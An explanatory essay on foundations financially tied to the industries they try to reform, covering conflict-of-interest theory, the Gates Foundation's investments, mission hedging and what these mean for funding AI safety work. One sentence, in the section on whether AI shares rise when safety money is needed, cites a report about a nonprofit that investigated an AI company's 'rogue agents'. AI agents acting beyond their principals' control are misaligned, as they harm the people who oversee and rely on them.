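# Foundations tied to the industries they try to reform, and the lessons for AI safety funding

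## Ways a foundation can depend on the industry it wants to change

Some foundations get money from the industry they are trying to change. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for polio and measles vaccination in the Niger Delta while it had $423 million invested in five oil companies responsible for most of the gas flares polluting the delta, according to *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007), a Los Angeles Times investigation. Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro, directly funded an anti-smoking body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The company promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years and was at first its only contributor, according to *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight* (Meyer, 2017).

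An entanglement is a standing tie of money, ownership or control between a foundation and the industry it seeks to change. Some entanglements are far easier to leave than others. The Gates Foundation could have sold its oil shares within days and gone on giving, while the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World would have had no money to give without Philip Morris.

Donations and grants for AI safety, which is work to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, raise the same questions because some come from AI companies and from people whose wealth depends on those companies. Such a funder may have to pay for research whose conclusions would lower the value of its holdings or anger its donors.

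### How a foundation works

Most foundations begin with a gift of cash or shares from a founder, a family or a company. A board of trustees or directors decides what to fund and how to invest what it has not yet spent. Those invested assets are the endowment, and the foundation pays for its grants from the returns or by selling some of the assets.

The IRS, the US tax authority, divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Public charities include churches, schools, hospitals and organisations that raise money from many sources. A private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually a single family or company, and mainly makes grants instead of running its own programmes. Private foundations face stricter rules because their bases of support and control are narrow, according to the IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2020* (2024). Supporters have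 influence over a public charity because it loses some of its income if it angers them, whereas a foundation with a full endowment doesn't depend on such supporters.

US law does require a private foundation to distribute roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year. The IRS defines that value as the market value of all assets except those the foundation uses for its charitable work, such as office buildings and computers, minus any debt it took on to buy the counted assets. The value is a 12-month average, according to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, so a single week of market swings does not determine the amount. A foundation with average investments of $1 billion and no debt must therefore distribute about $50 million a year.

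Grants and reasonable administrative costs count towards the $50 million, but gifts to an organisation that the foundation controls do not. The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. The IRS charges an initial tax of 30% on any shortfall, and a foundation that pays more than required can carry the excess forward for five years.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the foundation invests in. A foundation with a billion dollars of tobacco shares has the same $50 million obligation as one with a billion dollars of government bonds, and either can keep the other $950 million invested as it is.

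Most private foundations pay out only about 5% of their endowment a year, according to the Associated Press' *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*. Cohn (2026), in *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*, reported that the largest were only just above the 5% threshold. Trustees usually keep payouts low because they believe they have a duty to keep the foundation going for ever. To pay out 5% a year without shrinking, an endowment has to earn 5% on top of inflation and costs. That is hard to do, which gives a board good reason to resist any rule that would narrow its choice of investments.

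Boards can choose to give away more of their endowments. The Marguerite Casey Foundation, which began in 2001 with money from a founder of the delivery company UPS, gave away $130 million in 2025, about 15% of its roughly $870 million endowment. Its president told the Associated Press that the practical lesson was that the foundation could give more and still exist for a long time.

Investment returns matter even more to the sector than the payout rule suggests. US private foundations held nearly $1.8 trillion in 2025, up from about $653 billion in 2010, according to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies (2026). Since 2015 they have gained more from investments (over $1.2 trillion) than from new gifts (about $718 billion). A few boards also control most of the money. In the IRS figures for 2020, the 2% of foundations with at least $100 million held 68% of the assets.

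The charities, laboratories and campaign groups that a foundation funds can also depend heavily on it. The Marguerite Casey Foundation's grants, for example, cover a quarter of a recipient's budget for five years. An organisation in that position has reason to care what its funder thinks and where the funder's money comes from, even if it has never dealt with the company that provided it.

### What a conflict of interest is

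The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug and device companies have long paid for research and teaching. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave it a standard form in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which describes conditions under which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. For a foundation, it is the mission. The secondary interest is usually money, though it may be a career, a reputation or a favour to a friend.

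A secondary interest, such as money, ambition or friendship, is objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than the other two, not because it corrupts more.

A conflict of interest in this sense exists whether or not it influences anyone. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, uses the term for a set of circumstances and the risk they carry. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as that company's case reaches her court. If she then rules for the company to protect her shares, she has done something worse, which Thompson puts in a separate category that can include negligence, abuse of power and bribery. A foundation can therefore have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

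People accused of a conflict of interest often say that money would never influence them. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check, because most decisions have several motives, the people who make them do not always know their own, and a proper inquiry into each case would be slow and intrusive. Another common reply is that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances, but many of the people a decision affects lack the knowledge to do that, and experts may manage it only after the harm has happened. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict much as Thompson does, and says conflict rules serve to maintain public confidence as well as to protect the integrity of judgement. It also criticises institutions that say "relationships with industry" instead of "conflict", because the softer phrase hides the risk.

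The definition has limits that protect the accused. Thompson objects to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict because they let anyone with a suspicion bring a charge. He wants charges to be based on public facts and on experience of similar cases.

He also treats conflicts as a matter of degree. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to the budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The conflict is more serious when more people would suffer from a bad decision and when nobody independent reviews it. The two foundations at the start of this section differ widely in the relative size of the secondary interest. The oil holdings came to about 1% of an endowment that stood at $35 billion at the end of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Money clashes with mission*, while the anti-smoking foundation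 had only cigarette money. Both look weak on independent review, as private foundations generally do, because their boards answer to few outsiders.

A doctor with drug-company shares gains personally when the drug sells, whereas a foundation's trustees usually gain nothing when the endowment grows, because the extra money goes to the mission. The foundation still seems to have a conflict of interest, since an institution can come to protect its money for its own sake. This seems different from what the National Academies committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two real duties conflict and neither takes priority, because an endowment exists to serve the mission and its growth therefore ranks below the mission. Thompson similarly says that the risk of medical schools and research institutes compromising their mission for institutional gain has grown faster than the procedures for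 dealing with it.

### Six kinds of tie

Shares held for income are the loosest tie. The foundation owns a small part of a company and depends on it only for dividends and a rising share price. If it sold the shares, another investment could replace much of that return. The company hardly depends on the foundation. The danger is that the investments undo the good done by the grants. Douglas Bauer of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which advises foundations, told the Los Angeles Times that in the extreme case the result "would be a wash". Some foundations thought it impractical to police their holdings. The Hewlett Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts invested to maximize the money available for grants, and Hewlett's communications director said that if it hired a large staff to monitor the social effects of its investments, the newspaper might call to ask why it had so much overhead.

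A foundation can also hold shares in the industry as a hedge. In mission hedging, it buys assets that gain value when the problem it works on gets worse, so that it has more to spend when money is most needed. Suppose a climate funder puts $100 million into oil shares. If oil demand booms and the shares rise by 40%, it has $140 million to spend on a larger problem. If clean energy wins and the shares fall by half, it has $50 million but needs less. This dependence on the industry is deliberate and may be sound planning, but it means that the staff who run the endowment get their best returns when the staff who make the grants are making the least progress.

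Royalties tie a foundation to a single product. A medical charity may pay part of the cost of developing a drug and take a percentage of sales in return. The company needs the charity's money early, when the drug may still fail, but needs it much less once the drug is selling. The charity's income then depends on the drug's price and the number of prescriptions, and it could lose that income to a better rival drug or to the price cut that many of its patients would want.

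An industrial foundation is a nonprofit foundation that owns a controlling stake in a business, and the two depend on each other. The foundation can choose the company's directors, so the managers depend on its approval. It relies on the company's dividends, so a bad decade for the company could cost it most of its income. Unlike a small shareholder, it cannot claim to have no say in what the company does. Legal 500's *For The Greater Good* (2026) notes that US law discourages this arrangement through a tax on private foundations' "excess business holdings", from which public charities are exempt.

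A founder's fortune can tie a foundation to the industry strongly or barely at all. If the founder sold their stake long ago and gave the proceeds away, the company can take nothing back. If the fortune is still in company stock, a fall in the share price shrinks the next gift. The foundation also depends on the founder's willingness to keep giving, and the founder may have old colleagues in the industry and be very proud of it. A private conversation could persuade the founder to stop giving, even if the company does nothing.

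A foundation is most dependent on an industry when a company funds it directly, because the company pays year by year and can pay less or stop. Philip Morris International promised the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World $80 million a year, which was about 1% of the company's profits, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a critical reference page by tobacco-control researchers. In 2020 the company paid only $45 million. A company that withdraws such money loses some goodwill, while the foundation may have to close.

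These ties often overlap. If a founder endows a foundation with shares in his own company and the foundation never sells them, it depends on the industry through both the founder and the shares, and perhaps through control as well.

### Four questions to ask of any tie

The questions for each case are whether the tie changed what the foundation funded, whether it changed the research findings, whether the work lost its credibility because of it, and whether the foundation could have ended the tie.

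Changes in what a foundation funds are the hardest to detect, because the evidence would be grants that it didn't make. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, asked whether industry sponsors would begin to set medical research agendas. Peer review offers little protection against this because, as Thompson points out, it checks the results of particular projects better than the direction of research as a whole. Studies can each be sound and still all avoid the same awkward subject. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the foundation's grants with those it made before the tie existed, or with those of a funder that has the same mission and no such tie.

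Industry influence on findings is easier to detect than influence on the choice of subject. Researchers can compare the results of studies with and without industry money, and check who chose the methods and who could delay publication. A sponsor has less room to influence a study that closely follows conventional methods than one in which the investigator makes many choices. Even if the findings are unbiased, the choice of subject may not be, because a foundation can pay for honest research into the subjects that trouble its donor least.

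A foundation can lose credibility even when nobody has distorted the work it funds. Thompson notes that people may reject valid decisions and honest research when financial interests played a prominent part in producing them. One company-sponsored project can also raise doubts about other researchers at the same institution and make it harder for them to raise money elsewhere. For a foundation that wants to change an industry, lost credibility may be the greatest harm, since it usually needs regulators, journalists and other scientists to believe the work it pays for. The loss is fairly easy to detect, because researchers turn down the grants, journals hesitate to publish the work, or officials refuse to meet.

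The remedies open to a foundation depend on whether it could cut the tie. Thompson groups the remedies into disclosure, management and prohibition. Disclosure is usually necessary but seldom enough, because readers may be unable to judge what it means and may have no alternative if they dislike it. Some even become more trusting when they ought to be wary. Management includes selling the interest, blind trusts and independent oversight, and Thompson warns that without sustained outside oversight it amounts to permitting the conflict. Prohibition keeps the conflicted person out of some or all of the activity, which is a drawback when that person has knowledge nobody else has. Thompson's example is the discoverer of a new treatment, whose help in designing the trial may be needed to get valid results.

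How hard it is for a foundation to end its tie to an industry depends on the kind of tie. It can sell a small shareholding through a broker. It may be able to sell a royalty for a lump sum, if a buyer will take the risk. Selling a controlling stake changes who runs the company, and the new owner may be worse. A founder who made a fortune in the industry can still sell the shares, but cannot change where the money came from. A foundation with a single industry donor can end the tie only if someone else agrees to fund it.

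## The Gates Foundation's shares in companies its grants worked against

The Gates Foundation is the best-documented case of a foundation holding shares in harmful companies purely for income. In 2005 it made nearly $1.4 billion in grants, mainly for global health, and kept the rest of its money invested. On January 7 and 8, 2007, the Los Angeles Times published two articles comparing the investments with the grants.

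### How the reporters matched holdings to grants

The reporters collected the investment lists from the foundation's public tax forms for 2002 to 2005, later filings with the US stock market regulator, and thousands of pages of grant descriptions. They also did more than 90 interviews. They then looked for companies in the portfolio that seemed to be worsening a problem that a grant was supposed to ease.

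Piller and colleagues' most famous example was the Niger Delta, where the foundation funded vaccinations while holding shares in oil companies that flared gas there. The foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles immunisation and research worldwide. Its $423 million in oil shares was its entire investment in Eni, Royal Dutch Shell, Exxon Mobil, Chevron and Total, which also operate worldwide. Neither number measures what the foundation's money did in the delta. The health evidence was also thin. A local doctor blamed the flares for bronchitis and asthma, and a state health commissioner said they made children more susceptible to polio and measles, but Piller and colleagues acknowledged that no definitive study had documented the effects. The oil companies denied that flaring caused sickness.

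The evidence was better in Durban, South Africa, where a study found that more than half the children at a school near a refinery and a paper mill had asthma. A second study largely attributed the region's childhood asthma to sulphur dioxide and other industrial pollutants. The foundation held $295 million of shares in BP and $35 million in Shell, the refinery's joint owners, and $39 million in Anglo American, which owned the mill. In a nearby suburb, a $20 million Gates grant was paying for a trial of a gel to protect women from HIV. The refinery's managers accepted no responsibility for health problems and said they had cut sulphur dioxide emissions by two-thirds since 1997.

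Drug prices were the most direct conflict, because the endowment could gain from the same high prices that kept medicine from patients. The foundation called AIDS its top priority and held $169 million of shares in Abbott Laboratories, which made the AIDS drug Kaletra. A retired soldier in Lagos had to store his Kaletra on ice because the capsules melted in the heat. Pharmacists offered a version that needed no refrigeration for $246 a month, but his pension was only $115 a month. Abbott had cut its prices in poorer countries and given AIDS drugs to 25,000 patients. But the foundation demanded more of its grant recipients than of Abbott, because it expected them to make their inventions available at reasonable cost.

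### The $8.7 billion total

According to the Los Angeles Times, its reporters added up the conflicts by counting only companies ranked among the worst by four commercial services that rate companies' conduct for investors (Calvert, Innovest, KLD and Oekom). For pollution, they also used a similar Canadian list and a University of Massachusetts ranking of the 100 worst US air polluters, which is based on the amount and toxicity of the pollution and the number of people exposed. They compiled a list of drug companies from evaluations by some of the rating services, Doctors Without Borders and a coalition of religious investors, then checked it with experts and against more than 40 technical papers.

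The reporters' total came to at least $8.7 billion, or 41% of the foundation's assets excluding US and foreign government securities. That is about 25% of the whole $35 billion endowment. The real amount may have been higher, because the foundation gave no details of about $4.3 billion that it described as loans.

The method counts the foundation's whole stake in a company, even if only a small part of the business is harmful. It also combines companies that worked against the foundation's charitable goals with companies that only offended what the reporters called its "socially concerned philosophy", so some of the $8.7 billion may have had no connection to any grant. Professional raters also disagree. Walden Asset Management, a pioneer of socially responsible investing, owned BP shares and thought BP one of the better-run oil companies, according to The Seattle Times' *Gates Foundation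 faces multibillion-dollar dilemma*.

The investigation established that the foundation had billions of dollars in companies with very poor ratings and did not use the ratings to avoid those companies or to improve them. The 41% is not evidence, however, that the foundation chose worse companies than other investors did. Calvert alone declined to endorse 48 of the 100 largest US companies. The reporters' standard was stricter than Calvert's, but anyone with a broad portfolio would still have owned many companies that failed it.

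The reporting did not establish that the shares had influenced the grants. Some critics suspected that Microsoft, Bill Gates's company, was the influence instead, because it relied on the same strong intellectual property rules as the drug companies. Daniel Berman of Doctors Without Borders told the reporters that the foundation could help get drugs to the people who most needed them, but that this "conflicts with the interests of Microsoft". Pablo Eisenberg, a Georgetown University fellow, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates* (2007) whether the foundation had not invested in makers of generic HIV drugs because of worry about drug companies' intellectual property. Neither man pointed to a grant that the foundation had refused for this reason.

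### A review announced and mostly withdrawn

The foundation responded on January 10 with an online statement by its chief operating officer, Cheryl Scott, who said it would "review other strategies that can fulfill a social responsibility role". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Reviews Investments* (2007) took this as a sign of rethinking. In an interview that week, Scott described a systematic review, led by Bill and Melinda Gates, to look for cases so egregious that the foundation should not invest. She admitted that the current approach was "not 100% effective" but denied that she was responding to criticism, according to Mail & Guardian's *Gates Foundation may shift billions into ethical stocks* (2007).

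The shift of billions looked unlikely by Thursday, when Scott posted a second statement. Piller reported in *Gates Foundation to weigh new limits* that she now said, "we do not anticipate any change". She kept part of the promise, saying the investment team would discuss possible new exclusions in its regular reviews with the Gateses. But she ruled out ranking companies by their social record and said the foundation would remain a passive investor.

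Patty Stonesifer, the chief executive, then wrote to the Los Angeles Times that the foundation planned no changes to its investment policies. She called it "naive" to suggest that individual shareholders could change corporate policies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Chief Executive of Gates Foundation Clarifies Its Stance on Social Investing* (2007). She argued that grants were a much more direct way to help people.

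### The defence and the replies to it

Scott's second statement, *Our Investments* (Gates Foundation, 2007), was the first written account of the founders' investment philosophy. She argued that a foundation does the most good by becoming expert in a few chosen problems. She said lending laws and environmental regulation were important, but that other organisations should handle them.

Critics mostly accepted that the grants did good, but objected to how the foundation invested the other 95% of its money. The Center for Global Development's *The Gates Foundation & Policy Coherence* (2007) compared the foundation to a rich country whose trade and investment policies undercut its own aid. The center disclosed that it received Gates money. A government has some excuse for such conflicts, because its constituencies want different things, but a handful of people made all the foundation's decisions.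 The comparison is a good one. The grants save lives, which is an excellent reason to continue them, but it doesn't justify the same few people ignoring harm they could cheaply avoid.

Scott's colleague Monica Harrington had told the reporters that the investment managers' only goal was to earn returns that would pay for future grants. The foundation's case for owning polluters therefore rested on ordinary investment returns, since it did not claim to be mission hedging. The strength of that case depends on how much avoiding those companies would have cost. Piller, the investigation's lead reporter, later answered that some ethical funds beat the market, citing one that had done so over three years. One fund's three-year record is weak evidence, and Piller conceded that not every ethical fund does as well.

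If the foundation had moved the entire $8.7 billion into investments that returned one percentage point less, it would have earned $87 million less a year, or about 6% of what it granted in 2005. But one percentage point is only an assumption, and excluding a short list of companies would have cost much less than dropping every company the reporters counted.

The claim that a small shareholder changes nothing was more convincing about selling shares than about voting them. Scott wrote that if the foundation sold its tiny stake in a company, the sale would often go unnoticed. That is plausible, since the company loses no cash when its shares change hands, though the Rockefeller funds' later exit from oil is a better test. Voting is different because shareholders can act together. The Ford Foundation voted on more than 600 shareholder proposals a year, including ones on climate and AIDS. Investors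 with more than $30 trillion had jointly pressed large companies to disclose their carbon emissions, but the Gates Foundation had not joined them. Its managers did vote its shares, but Scott cited only one vote against a company's position, on an HIV proposal, and would not name the company.

Two months later, Stonesifer herself weakened this part of the defence. In *Evaluating the Gates Foundation*, Stonesifer (2007) said the foundation influenced businesses by working with them directly. Her example was its partnership with the drug company Merck and the government of Botswana, through which 85% of people there who needed HIV treatment were receiving it. If drug companies listened to the foundation as a partner, they might also have listened to it as a shareholder. She also said the foundation would discourage bad behaviour "quietly behind the scenes", which outsiders have no way to check.

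Scott's last argument was that judging companies takes too much time. She told The Seattle Times that the foundation would need 500 people to screen investments and would rather have them working on its programmes. In the written statement, she also asked whether a company should fail the screen if 1% of its output went into cigarette packaging, how far back the foundation should look, and how a company could appeal.

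Other funders also had trouble with these hard questions. The Ford Foundation excluded only tobacco companies, partly because its chief investment officer thought that judging large, complex corporations could be a "slippery slope". But the figure of 500 staff is hard to believe, because commercial services already sold ratings and the Needmor Fund, with only $27 million, used screens for pollution, workers' rights and repressive governments. Scott had a good case against ranking every company on every issue, but a much weaker one against excluding a few whose conduct directly undermined a Gates programme.

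### The trust that holds the money

The foundation had long kept its grantmaking staff and its investment managers apart. In October 2006, three months before the articles, it split the two functions into separate legal entities, according to the Gates Foundation's *Foundation Trust* (2023). The foundation makes the grants, while a trust owns and invests the endowment and transfers money to the foundation as needed. In 2024 the trust transferred about $8.1 billion.

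The separation does guard against one kind of bias, because a programme officer who doesn't know what the trust plans to buy has less reason to favour its companies when awarding a grant. The Gates Foundation says that its board and staff, apart from Bill Gates, have no influence over investment decisions and can see only what the trust has to publish.

But the critics were mainly worried about harm done by the companies the foundation held shares in, and the new trust did not change those holdings. Piller and colleagues described the trust as formalising the firewall between grants and investments, which had allowed the foundation to invest while ignoring that harm. The foundation employs people who know a great deal about AIDS drugs and childhood disease, but the firewall keeps them out of decisions about owning shares in drug companies and polluters.

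Bill Gates also has authority over both the foundation and the trust. He and Melinda Gates were originally the trust's only trustees, and he has been the sole trustee since Melinda French Gates resigned in 2024. Neither entity controls the other, but the foundation has the legal right to demand everything the trust owns, according to the Gates Foundation Trust's *Financial Statements*. The foundation therefore still benefits from the trust's gains. In Thompson's terms, the foundation manages the conflict without independent outside oversight.

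### Tobacco, Sudan and later sales

Even in 2007 the foundation excluded two kinds of investment: shares that created a personal conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates, and shares in companies whose profits depended centrally on activity the couple found egregious. In practice the second rule meant tobacco. A foundation executive explained that the Gateses considered tobacco always harmful, which distinguishes it from oil or medicine. But the rule had gaps, and at the end of 2005 the foundation held at least $43 million in companies with close links to tobacco profits, including a large maker of cigarette packaging and several convenience store chains.

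Scott admitted that the exclusion had probably not changed what tobacco companies did, and said the Gateses had decided not to own the shares "in any case". The foundation thus accepted that it could have a reason to refuse to own a company even when selling would achieve nothing, and the remaining disagreement was about which companies were bad enough. Eisenberg argued that if the Gateses could screen for tobacco, they could screen for other major harms, and that the money was no longer theirs because they had received large tax breaks for putting it in an institution that served the public.

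A harder case came up in May 2007. Warren Buffett had pledged the foundation billions of dollars in shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, which owned a stake in PetroChina. PetroChina's state-owned parent drilled for oil in Sudan, where the government used oil money to support a militia linked to atrocities in Darfur. Meanwhile, the foundation was giving several million dollars to relief groups in the region. Buffett replied to critics that PetroChina itself did not drill in Sudan. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Under Fire for Owning Berkshire Stock* (2007) also quoted an investment manager who doubted that the violence would stop if Berkshire sold its stake. Berkshire and PetroChina both stood between the foundation and the company that drilled, and a ban on all connections that distant would rule out a great many investments.

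The foundation eventually treated investments in Sudan as egregious, as it did those in tobacco. In a 2014 article in The Nation, *How the Gates Foundation's Investments Are Undermining Its Own Good Works*, Piller reported that the foundation had pulled its money out of companies that financed the Darfur genocide but returned to some of them, including the Chinese construction company NORINCO International, once public attention faded. He also found that it held more than $1.2 billion in companies such as BP, Shell and Exxon Mobil, and $30 million in coal.

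In June 2014 the trust sold its whole stake in G4S, a British security company that human rights activists had criticised for its contracts with Israeli prisons. In the last quarter of that year it sold all its shares in McDonald's ($1 billion), Coca-Cola ($914.2 million) and Exxon Mobil ($765.9 million), according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2015). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Divests From McDonald's, Coca-Cola, Exxon* (2015) reported that a spokesman declined to discuss the reasons.

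Divestment means selling shares on principle and not buying them again, and these sales don't clearly fit that definition, though headlines used the word. The G4S sale followed a campaign, so pressure may have played a part. The sales at the end of 2014 are harder to explain by principle, because they included shares in hamburger and soft drink companies as well as oil companies. By mid-2026 the trust owned McDonald's shares again, worth about $91 million.

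### What the trust owns in 2026

The trust is now much larger than the endowment the reporters examined. Its net assets were $89.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Gates Foundation (2026). Oil has become a minor part of it. At the end of 2024, energy and utility shares worth $255 million made up about 0.3% of the trust's investments, while in the 2007 articles BP and the five Niger Delta companies alone made up about 2% of the endowment. The 2024 figure excludes bonds, pooled funds and $2.8 billion of commodities, some of which may depend on oil.

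The trust's quarterly filings give more recent figures, but only for its US-traded shares. These shares were worth $29.9 billion on September 30, 2026, down from $47.8 billion in mid-2025, according to HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust*, a page that tracks the filings. The largest holding was Berkshire Hathaway, at about $6.2 billion, or 20.7% of the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Foundation Sells 2.2M Berkshire Hathaway Shares in Q3* (2026).

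Three months earlier the trust had also held $6.8 billion in the construction and mining equipment maker Caterpillar, $6.2 billion in Canadian National Railway and $140 million in the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, according to Financial Express' *Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation trust portfolio*. In 2014 Piller counted Caterpillar as a maker of military equipment, and he also objected to alcohol, so by his standard the trust still has a large conflict, though much less of it is in oil. Critics of sugary drinks could add Coca-Cola FEMSA, a Latin American bottler. The trust has owned shares in it for more than two decades and held about $671 million of them in September, according to Köhler's *Gates Foundation Trust*.

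The trust cut its Microsoft holding by about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bill Gates Selling These 5 Stocks in 2026* (2026). It still had 7.7 million shares, worth $3.7 billion, at the end of the year, as Krasnova reported. Microsoft was not among the trust's 24 reported holdings in mid-2026.

The recent sales seem to have more to do with raising cash than with ethics. Phillips (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Stopped Giving Bill Gates's Foundation Berkshire Shares* that the trust sells its Berkshire shares because Buffett's 2006 terms require the foundation to spend each of his gifts. 2026 was the first year since then that he gave it no new shares. The foundation plans to spend its money and close on December 31, 2045, so the trust will also have to sell its other investments by then, regardless of how the companies behave.

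## Investing in a harmful industry in order to fund work against it

The Los Angeles Times articles prompted calls for the Gates Foundation to sell its oil shares. According to the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), the articles gave the economist Brigitte Roth Tran nearly the opposite idea, that some foundations should hold a financial stake in the companies they oppose. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) presents what she describes as the first formal model of this choice and calls the strategy mission hedging.

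An anti-smoking foundation, for example, might buy tobacco shares so that it has more to spend when smoking rises. Foundations did not generally invest this way when Roth Tran wrote. Some sold shares in companies they objected to and others ignored what the companies did, but in her view neither group considered whether the shares would rise when their grants became more valuable.

### The model

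The foundation in Roth Tran's model wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking or pollution. It divides its endowment among several investments. Then an outside event changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. It aims to choose the investments that leave the least damage, on average, after that spending.

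Hedging helps only if an extra dollar of grants does more good when there is more harm. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. First, the damage may grow faster as the harm increases. For example, a species may survive losing the first part of its habitat but not the last. Second, the remedy's effect may be proportional to the size of the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit will help more people when more people smoke.

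Call the good done by an extra grant dollar *V*, and the industry's return minus the return on a neutral investment *R*. If the foundation's purchases do not themselves add to the harm, it gains by moving a little more money into the industry whenever

Cov(*V*, *R*) + E[*V*] × E[*R*] > 0

The first term is the covariance, which is positive when the industry tends to do well at times when grants do the most good. The second is the average difference in returns multiplied by the average value of a grant dollar. A foundation can therefore accept a lower average return from the industry if the covariance is large enough. It should keep investing in the industry until the sum of the two terms falls to zero or it has no more money to move there.

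Roth Tran splits the covariance into a part that comes from the whole stock market and a part that comes from one company. A charity that trains unemployed people needs more money in recessions, so it should avoid shares that fall with the market. A group that protects open land may want shares that rise with the market, because developers build more in good times. Ordinary investors try to remove company-specific risk by owning many different shares, while a mission hedger keeps some of it on purpose. For example, a rise in smoking can lift tobacco shares without much effect on the rest of the economy.

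The full model adds three possible drawbacks: donors may give less, the investment may increase the harm, and the trustees may hate owning the shares. The American Economic Association gives the example of an anti-tobacco group whose founder's parents died of lung cancer. Losing donors is not a concern for most private foundations, since 64% received no donations in 2011.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. A foundation can invest $100 in either a neutral asset, which will be worth $110 whatever happens, or an industry asset, which will be worth $150 in a boom and $70 in a bust. Boom and bust are equally likely. A grant dollar does 3 units of good in a boom, when the industry causes more harm, and 1 unit in a bust.

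| Investment | Good done in a boom | Good done in a bust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral asset | 110 × 3 = 330 | 110 × 1 = 110 | 220 |
| Industry asset | 150 × 3 = 450 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 260 |

Both assets are worth $110 on average, so the extra 40 units come entirely from having more money when it does more good. The industry asset would be as good a choice even if it lost money on average. If it were worth $20 less in both cases, its average value would be $90, and the foundation would still do 220 units of good.

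The advantage disappears if owning the industry asset makes the foundation's grants more than about 15% less effective, because 85% of 260 is roughly 220. That could happen if researchers turned down its money or officials stopped trusting the studies it paid for. Roth Tran finds it hard to imagine grantees refusing Gates Foundation money over its investments, and she suggests that a foundation explain its strategy to the public. But the Gates Foundation is an enormous funder with a small part of its money in any one harmful industry, and an anti-smoking group with most of its endowment in tobacco would find its strategy much harder to explain.

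The result also depends heavily on the assumption that grants are three times as valuable in a boom as in a bust. If a grant dollar did 2.2 units of good in a boom and 1.8 in a bust, the industry asset would yield 228 units, compared with 220 for the alternative, and a 4% loss of effectiveness would make it the worse choice.

### Whether AI shares rise when safety money is most needed

Real shares track the value of grants much less reliably than the shares in the example, which always rise when grants become more valuable. One estimate for AI put the correlation between a simple hedging portfolio and AI progress at 0.3 at best. If the link in the example were that weak, the gain would shrink from 40 units to 12, and the investment would no longer be worthwhile if it reduced the foundation's effectiveness by more than about 5%. A more favourable calculation valued an AI hedge at an extra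 2% of return a year, but that result depends on how much more useful money would be if advanced AI arrived soon, which nobody knows. The calculation assumed it would be ten times as useful.

Mission hedging is easy to confuse with an ordinary bet on AI. Many people who worry about AI also think the stock market underestimates it, so they expect AI shares to beat other shares. If they are right, even a donor whose only cause is mosquito nets should own AI shares. The argument for hedging has to hold even if AI shares earn no more than others on average, so both assets in the example have the same average value.

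*A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, an online essay, treats AI safety as one of the strategy's two most promising uses, because supporters of AI safety are often certain that the cause is important. Certainty matters because a hedge ties the funder's money to one problem. A funder that may later switch causes is better off seeking the highest expected return. Roth Tran similarly expects the benefit of hedging to be smaller for a foundation with several missions.

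Some critics think AI shares move in the wrong direction for a hedge. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a post about donors in the effective altruism movement, argues that donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI investments would probably crash. In September 2026, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* similarly argued that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for the outside groups that investigate AI companies just as the case for their work became stronger.

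The post also gives the obvious reply that AI shares are most likely to crash because AI turned out to be less powerful than investors expected, in which case there would be less danger to spend money on. Both kinds of crash are possible, and the rarer one could matter more. Suppose that three out of four busts in the example are disappointments, in which a grant dollar does 1 unit of good, and the fourth is a disaster, in which it does 9. The average in a bust is 3 units, the same as in a boom, so the hedge is worth nothing.

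Shares in a single AI company are an even less certain hedge. If a donor holds shares in a company they consider more careful than its rivals, safety work may most need money when a rival overtakes that company, which is when the shares would do badly. *Most donors get risk wrong* warns people whose wealth is in one AI company that such companies can lose value quickly. Shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026.

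### Listed shares and money for start-ups

Buying or selling a company's listed shares does not change how much cash the company has, though Roth Tran observes that people sometimes mistake buying shares for giving it money. Very large purchases could raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise capital, but she found little evidence that a foundation's trades would change what a company does. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a modest stake in a big listed company doesn't speed up the industry.

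It is much less safe for a start-up, which sells new shares and can use the money to hire researchers and rent computers. An early investor therefore helps the industry grow unless somebody else would have invested the same amount on the same terms. Even then, a respected investor may help the company recruit staff. In the example, hedging produces 40 extra units of good, so the investment would be a mistake if it sped up the industry enough to do more than 40 units of harm.

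### Jaan Tallinn's investments in AI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made a fortune from the sale of Skype and has spent years warning that AI could threaten humanity. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He also led the first funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The round raised $124 million, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also took part.

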